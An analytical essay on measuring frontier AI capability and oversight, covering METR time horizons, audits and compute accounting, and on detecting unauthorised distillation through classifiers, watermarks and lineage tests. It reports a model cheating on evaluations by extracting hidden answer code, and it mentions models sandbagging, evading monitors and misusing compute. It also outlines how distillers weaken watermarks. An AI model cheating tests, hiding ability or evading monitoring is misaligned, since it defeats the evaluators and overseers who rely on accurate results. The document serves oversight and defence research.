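METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success, which has roughly this form:

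$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. With β = 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a 2-hour task.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. If a model solves nearly everything, the results show only that its horizon is longer than the longest tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

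The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
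|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. So an outside judgement about one of the most capable models available relied on the company's own results and an extrapolation of that trend.

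METR published a new version of its time horizon plot in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

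Longer tasks help only for a while. If METR raised the reliable limit from 16 hours to 160, models whose horizons doubled every three or four months would reach the new limit in about 10 to 13 months. A 160-hour task also takes a person about a month of full-time work, so each human attempt is expensive. People must grade open-ended tasks, which makes frequent testing harder.

### How far to trust the trend

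The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler examined METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a measured horizon of 8 hours could be anything from 3.5 to 18 hours. This is a problem for developers because a capability threshold is set at a level of capability, not a rate of growth.

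Multiplying the length of a task by ten doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in recent years may come from models improving within that easier range.

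In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the tests are too tidy. He says that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than test results imply, and that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, developers have more time than the chart suggests. But hacking and code optimisation are fairly similar to METR's tasks, so slow progress on messy office work is only somewhat reassuring.

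### Tests are too far apart

In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Newsroom America gives about four months. If the horizon doubles every d days, then over T days it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

Six months is one and a half doublings at the slower rate and just over two at the faster one.

| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
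|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 17-fold |

Suppose a developer's best model has an 8-hour horizon in January and the developer tests again in July. By then, the horizon of its best model would be about 23 or 33 hours. If the developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 20 hours, it would learn that it had passed that threshold three weeks to two months late, plus the week or two that the test takes.

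These rates are averages over many public models, but progress comes in jumps. A developer may also train several models between tests. The Indian Express reports that the three unreleased Anthropic models METR identified finished training in July, August–September and September–October, so tests six months apart could miss two of them.

An evaluator can allow for the gap by judging the next few months of development as well as the current model. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was also unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an incremental improvement, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. This approach works as long as progress is gradual and the developer tells the evaluator about any important change in its training methods.

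### Post-training changes a model after its test

A test result applies to one set of weights running in one harness. If the developer fine-tunes the model or improves the harness, the old result may no longer hold. Gao and colleagues' experiment showed that even a little training can make a large difference.

This makes it hard to say when a developer should repeat its tests. Full tests after every fine-tuning run would be slow and expensive. Requiring them only after a large increase in training compute would miss distillation that uses little compute. In the earlier example, one round added less than 0.1% to the student's training compute. A practical compromise would be to run a short automatic test after every change to the weights, and the full set whenever the short one shows an unexpected gain.

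### A test may not draw out full ability

Before its main test, METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. These steps change the software around the model but not its weights, so they can't bring out an ability that the model shows only after further training. A model may also score below its real ability because it has learned to hold back in some situations.

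Fine-tuning on the test task can reveal such hidden ability. The tester trains the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks, then tests it on the rest. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but after training on 50 solutions it solves 60% of the tasks it hasn't seen. Fifty examples are probably too few to teach that much hacking from scratch, so the model most likely had much of the ability already.

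To check whether the training added ability or revealed ability that was hidden, the tester can train a weaker model on the same 50 solutions. If that model's score rises only from 10% to 15%, the examples themselves taught little.

A tester without correct solutions to train on can instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it succeeds. This fails if the model never solves the task during training. Both methods require permission to train the model, which many outside evaluators don't have, and both produce a more dangerous copy that the developer must guard. For very long tasks, there may also be too few correct solutions to train on.

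Fine-tuning a model as part of testing matters most before a company releases the model's weights. People who ignore the developer's safeguards can train a released model on the skill they want, so a test of the untouched model would understate what they could do with it.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds as they stood in early 2026. The last column gives the testing intervals from earlier versions of the policies, which all three companies have since revised. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

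| Company | Threshold for AI research ability | Earlier rule on when to test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements (2024) |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Every twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) |
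| Google DeepMind | The model could significantly accelerate AI development | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) |

At the growth rates above, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in three months and 2.8 to 4.2 in six months. The two Anthropic risk reports that METR has reviewed, from February and August 2026, were six months apart.

The thresholds require different evidence. OpenAI can compare a model's help with that of a human engineer, although staff may overestimate how much the model helps them. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify how much acceleration counts as significant. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, so the company can confirm crossing it only after progress has sped up for long enough to measure.

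Anthropic was close to that threshold in autumn 2026, and which side it fell on depended on how the acceleration was measured. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, compared with 1.7-fold in an Anthropic system card, because METR included unreleased models, as Infobae reports. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

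The choice of baseline also affects how fast progress looks. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018–2024. Epoch's index rose much more slowly before April 2024 than after, so the same recent progress would look faster against the older baseline. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

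METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after that date. At the two growth rates above, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 over those 113 days.

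### Measuring oversight as well as ability

Chan and colleagues argue that ability tests cover only part of the problem. Developers also need to know whether their oversight is keeping up, so the paper defines an oversight gap:

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

Having enough staff and tools doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 changes that need review, and the staff have time to review 400 but review only 250. The gap is 750 changes, including 150 that the staff had time to review. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check or by leaving fewer people who understand it. It can narrow the gap if AI makes fewer mistakes than people or helps them find errors.

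The paper proposes 14 metrics in four groups. The last column here applies them to growth that nobody has noticed.

| Group | Metric | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Research skill that the company isn't using yet |
| | 2. Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | The point at which people stop improving the results |
| | 3. Trials in which an AI tries to evade oversight | How many unauthorised actions monitoring would miss |
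| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | A growing tendency to cheat or deceive |
| | 5. Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Gains from better methods or data, without a larger training run |
| Surveys | 6. Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Faster research, though people may overestimate it |
| | 7. AI's role in major decisions | Training runs or releases that people approved on AI's advice |
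| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Less time spent checking AI's work |
| | 9. Defects in AI-written work | Errors that got past reviewers |
| | 10. Incidents in which AI subverts research | Attempts to hide work or manipulate test results |
| Organisation | 11. Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people in a position to notice a change |
| | 12. Compute used for each activity | A shift towards AI agents, or jobs that nobody can explain |
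| | 13. Compute's share of research spending | Work moving from staff to machines |
| | 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | Whether an agent could start a training run by itself |

Companies already collect some of this information. They have surveyed staff and published data on AI use, including Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's monitors was a trial of the third kind. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute use and spending shares relatively easy to report, and think tracking defects would take the most effort.

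The metrics are most useful together. A rising compute share could mean that chips have become more expensive, but if reviewers are also spending less time on AI-written work and finding more defects in it later, the company has a clearer warning. Metrics 3, 10 and 12 could help catch an AI system acting without permission, while most of the others concern authorised models. The company would learn little from any of the metrics about people who run a downloaded or stolen model elsewhere.

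Many of the metrics also show automation only after it has happened. AI might do nearly all the research while a single human task still limits the pace. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, so a company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated.

### Comprehension audits

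A company can nominally review every change and still have nobody who understands what it is building. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination to test for this. The paper also offers some evidence that people are reviewing less carefully. In a study of open-source AI projects, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code, so AI-written code may not be the only cause.

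The process has six stages:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge learn the company's systems and methods.
2. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases.
3. They choose pieces of work to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs such as very little human review.
4. They question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers.
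5. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the company can appeal.
6. A review board looks for trends and updates the standards.

To pass, at least one team member must adequately answer each question about the design, the software's behaviour and the research process, though different members can answer different questions. Someone must also show reasonable care over the main findings and the analysis of results. If the team fails, the company must pause any release or internal use that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can lead to the withdrawal of earlier releases.

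Auditors don't need to examine everything to detect a widespread problem. If a share f of the work would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If f is 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. At 90 minutes each, 17 meetings take about 26 hours, but the experts' preparation would take much longer.

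Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier company, and Bodkin and colleagues admit the grading rules are immature. Staff might study hard for the meeting, although the short notice is meant to prevent this. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and those that do often depend on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. A secret project could avoid the audits, and the proposal doesn't cover people who use open-weight models.

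The more basic limit is that a team can understand how it trained a model without knowing what the model can do. The audits don't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could describe every step of a distillation run, pass the audit, and still be surprised by the student model's hacking skill, so the audits need capability tests alongside them. The audits would mainly help with authorised models, by making it less likely that a company makes important changes without anyone understanding them.

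### Testing at checkpoints during training

During training, developers regularly save the model's weights as checkpoints. Testing these would show when an ability appeared, and a developer could stop training before it grew further. This is the most direct remedy when an authorised model becomes more capable than its tests showed, especially if the developer also tests after each round of post-training. It would not catch a training run that the developer doesn't know about or help with a model that other people hold.

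METR's full procedure would be too slow for frequent checkpoints. It involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people must check the results for cheating. A developer could run a small automated test at every checkpoint and use the full procedure only when there are signs of a jump in capability. The developer would have to keep the test questions out of the training data and change them from time to time, or the scores would gradually become less reliable.

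OpenAI has tried parts of this. After tests on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for the model's further development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. At the time, it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI described the wider security work as very costly and said it had delayed its research. These steps show that a company can act before release, but OpenAI has not published a fixed schedule of capability tests at checkpoints.

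### Accounting for all compute

A company could also record every job run on its chips, including who approved it and why, and check that the records add up to the total chip-hours used. This could catch an AI system that starts its own training run on the company's machines. Each approved fine-tuning run could also prompt a new test of the authorised model. This method can't cover chips that someone rents or owns elsewhere unless their owner keeps similar records.

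Chan and colleagues rate collecting compute data as moderately to highly feasible, since companies already track compute to control costs. Sorting the data by purpose is harder. The records would also have to be nearly complete, because a distillation run can be too small to set off an alarm for unusually large jobs. Requiring every job to have a named owner before it starts could stop such a run.

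Even perfect records of compute use could miss an AI system that misuses an approved job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face drew on computing power from many authorised tests, so the compute used might still have matched the compute approved. The company therefore also needs to monitor what its jobs are doing. OpenAI's monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token it writes and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automatic investigators. OpenAI estimates that this requires roughly 20% more compute than running the monitored inference alone. No frontier company has published a complete account of its compute that outsiders could check.

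### Embedding outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who tests a model only before release sees little of how the company trained it or used it internally. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It considered this impossible to check without deep access to the company's internal systems. Evaluators working inside the company could see unreleased models, training plans and incident records as they appear.

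Developers could catch an authorised model that had become more capable than its tests showed. They might also notice an AI system acting without permission if they could inspect logs and test the monitors. They would have little chance of catching people who use a model outside the company, though they might find signs that someone had stolen it.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a tiny expense for a frontier company. The shortage of qualified evaluators and the risk of leaking trade secrets are probably harder to deal with than the expense.

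The study is also the closest thing to a trial, although Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that it was separate from the company's plan for embedded evaluators. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic said it redacted evidence that could help other developers go faster. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

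Both companies have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The value of that access will depend on whether the evaluators can publish warnings the company would prefer to keep private.

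## Can unauthorised distillation be detected?

The owner of a closed model can often detect a large distillation campaign, because thousands of accounts make similar requests. A small campaign is much harder to notice, and tests on the finished student model rarely prove which model taught it. Most of the evidence comes from campaigns against American companies in 2026. People ran those campaigns, so the evidence is only indirect about what an AI system acting on its own could do in secret.

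### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, about 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Most of the requests were about programming, tool use and reasoning, and DeepSeek also used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

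Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Google has also reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

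By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in June and July. The total, about 190 million, is nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the campaigns it finds.

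Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as their own, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Forwarded questions are hard to distinguish from normal use because they come from real users. SenseTime allegedly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, which doesn't require an Anthropic account.

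The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

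OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes another campaign. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or accessing a database. The campaign began quietly on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators were working together.

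### How strong is the evidence against the companies?

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that month that it was too soon to know whether Kimi K3 had been distilled from OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In 2025, DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But R1's base model was trained on web pages, some of which probably contained AI-written text.

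Anthropic says it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and by checking the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. This sounds like a reasonable basis for its accusations, but outsiders can't check it without the logs. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

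The agencies' warning lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The list can't be right as written, though DeepSeek may have used some of the listed models for later updates. The agencies also say that Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model openly, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to distil it.

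The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 is also hard to confirm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of the misuse cases it describes, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. According to Infobae, Anthropic described how Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the defences were too strong. If that was the one case, Anthropic had not found the campaign that the agencies describe.

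The American companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Still, three companies have separately reported such campaigns, so it seems likely that large-scale collection took place. There is much less public evidence about what each accused company did with the data.

### Does distillation explain why open models are so close behind?

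Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by an average of about three months on its capabilities index. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from the accused companies, and Anthropic argues that those companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

The amount of data is large enough to make this plausible. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1. Infobae reports that Alibaba allegedly turned the collected reasoning into fine-tuning data for three versions of its Qwen models. The timing is also plausible, since a distiller can begin collecting data on the day a teacher model is released, as MiniMax did.

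But sceptics have good arguments. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure are less than a fifth of those 800,000 examples, and many exchanges would not make useful training data. The accused companies also pretrained their own base models, which takes far more data and compute than distillation, and they employ skilled researchers who can build on published work. Fable 5's answers could probably have influenced only the last stage of Kimi K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot was already denying in July that K3 was distilled.

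Some of the benefit may have come from AI-assisted research rather than distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build its training infrastructure and work on model architecture, and the agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software. Blocking the collection of training data might not stop this use, which looks like ordinary programming.

The best way to measure how much the collected answers helped would be to train the same student with and without them. The accused companies could run this comparison, but outsiders can't. In the CTGT experiment, a student trained on its own outputs did as well as one trained on a stronger model's, so the teacher may not account for all of a student's gain.

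Anthropic's tighter defences in October might have provided a rough test. If Claude's reasoning was essential to the Chinese models, their progress should have slowed once it became harder to get. But DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their next models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. This claim comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs to support it. Distillation probably shortens the lag in programming, tool use and reasoning, but nobody has shown by how much.

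Even a partial effect could be dangerous if concentrated in one skill. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US standards centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### What the teacher's owner can see

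A single distillation request often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The purpose becomes clear only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Model owners therefore look for large numbers of very similarly worded prompts that focus on a few valuable skills. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need.

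These signs vary a lot between campaigns. Dividing the published figures gives a rough idea of how busy each account was:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu, one method | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Moonshot, forwarded questions | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
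| OpenAI's July spike | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

A limit on each account's use might have exposed Alibaba's campaign, but it would have missed Moonshot's, where a typical account asked roughly as many questions as an ordinary person. To find a campaign like that, the owner has to find links between accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Once the owner has identified a few accounts in a network, it can use such links to find the rest.

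Owners also use classifiers, which are models that check each request or answer for signs of extraction. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI checks both what users send and what its models return, including data the models pass to other tools. OpenAI also trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, while still explaining their answers to people who ask for ordinary reasons. Checking individual requests can stop an attempt before any data leaves. Investigating whole accounts can find campaigns that these checks miss because each request seems innocent.

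Each company sees only its own traffic, so if distillers spread their requests over four providers, each provider sees roughly a quarter of the evidence. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their data. OpenAI already shares signs of abuse with other model providers, according to Asianet Newsable.

### How much have the defences improved?

Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence. Its main defence is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1% and considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping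 to build bioweapons. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting, and charges users for blocked requests.

OpenAI tested its defences with six attacking models that adapted their attempts to the system's responses. The average success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

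Both companies reported these results themselves, and the results measure different things. Anthropic's figure describes its real service, but the company can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true fall is smaller than reported if some distillers have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI knew about every attack in its test, so it could count the successes accurately, but human attackers may think of methods that the automated ones didn't try.

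Cutting the data collected by a large percentage can still leave enough to train a useful student. If Alibaba had collected 99% less, it would still have had about 1.5 million exchanges, almost twice the 800,000 examples used to train the R1 students. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would produce 2,000 reasoning traces, twice as many as s1 was trained on. But a million attempts would be much easier to notice than 2,000 successful ones, so the two levels of defence work better together.

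The false positive rate also becomes more of a problem when distillation is rare. If π is the share of requests that come from distillers, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged requests that really come from distillers is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

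| Share of all requests that are distillation | Share of flagged requests that are distillation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

So a classifier that works well against an industrial campaign may produce mostly false alarms when the distiller is small. The owner can still withhold the reasoning in flagged cases, which does little harm to innocent users. Banning accounts on this basis would be much less fair, unless other evidence linked them to a campaign.

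Stronger defences at one company may also move the problem to another. IBTimes UK cites sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. A 90% fall at Anthropic therefore doesn't imply the same fall across the industry.

### Watermarks that carry over to the student

An owner who misses a campaign may still find traces of it in the student. One method is to put a statistical watermark in the teacher's text. Before the teacher picks each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half, and the software slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has N tokens and G of them are green, the usual test is

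$$z = \frac{G - 0.5N}{\sqrt{0.25N}}$$

In unmarked text, about half the tokens are green and z is close to zero. A student trained on marked text picks up a weak bias towards green tokens. If 52% of its tokens are green, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a z of about 1.3, and unmarked text would score at least that high by chance about one time in ten. A sample of 10,000 tokens gives a z of 4, which unmarked text would reach by chance only about one time in 30,000. The calculation treats each token as independent, so the tester has to remove repeated passages.

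Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. With access to the student's weights, they could detect training on watermarked text even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The probability of getting such a strong result by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. The method can therefore have a very low false positive rate, but it works only if the teacher's owner began watermarking before the distiller collected the answers.

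A distiller can weaken the watermark by rewriting the answers before training. If this reduced the excess of green tokens from 2 percentage points to 0.2, the tester would need 100 times as much text, or about a million tokens, for the same confidence. A tester could generate that much from a downloaded model. But Leyi Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a targeted form of rewriting removed the inherited watermark entirely. They also removed it by adjusting the finished student's outputs, with little loss of what it had learned. According to Infobae, Zhipu allegedly "cleaned" Claude's reasoning before using it, though the purpose may not have been to remove a watermark.

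A positive result shows that a model was trained on marked text, but does not show that its developer broke any rules. The developer might have bought the text from a vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, or collected it from public web pages without knowing where it came from.

### Testing a model's ancestry

Lineage tests measure similarities between models and don't need a watermark. If an investigator has both models' weights, comparing them can show that one is a modified copy of the other. This is useful when somebody steals a model, but a distilled student normally starts from different weights, so comparing the weights would reveal nothing unusual.

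An investigator can instead compare the two models' answers to a large set of prompts. Some agreement is normal because most models train on similar web pages and correct answers tend to be alike, so the test measures how often unrelated models agree and checks whether the suspected pair agrees significantly more often. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tried this in 2025 on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The test correctly identified 80 to 90% of the models derived from another, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived.

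Those figures come from models adapted from existing ones, for example by fine-tuning. Distillation into a separate base model should leave weaker similarities, and a student with several teachers would resemble each of them less. A distiller could also train the student further with reinforcement learning, which would change its answers. An error rate of 5 to 10% among flagged models is too high to support a serious accusation without other evidence, and the rate would be higher if few of the models tested were really derived.

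Distillation is also often legal and authorised. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3, and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for making their own versions of its models. Even if a test could perfectly identify the teacher model, investigators would still have to find out whether its owner had given permission.

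### Answers that make poor training data

A model's owner can also try to make its answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes one method, antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher picks each token. If p(y) is the teacher's ordinary probability of token y, the new probability is

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(y)}$$

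The temperature τ works as it does in ordinary sampling, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The owner estimates Δ using a small model that stands in for the unknown student. Δ is high for tokens that would make the stand-in worse if it trained on them, so the teacher samples those tokens more often.

In the earlier sentence about dinner, the teacher gave tea, coffee and cocoa probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If Δ is −0.5 for tea, 0 for coffee and 1 for cocoa, and τ and λ are both 1, the new probabilities are about 0.47, 0.22 and 0.30. All three answers still make sense to a customer, but a student would learn a probability for cocoa three times as high as the teacher's original one. As λ rises, the teacher's answers get worse too, though the students' performance falls faster. The method also requires running the stand-in twice for every token, which adds to the computation needed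 for each answer.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a less expensive defence that changes the style of the reasoning. When the researchers paraphrased the altered text with DIPPER, a program that rewrites whole paragraphs, student models trained on the result still did poorly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But paraphrasing with DIPPER is a fairly weak test, because a modern language model can rewrite the text much more thoroughly, and anyone able to run a large distillation campaign can also run such a model.

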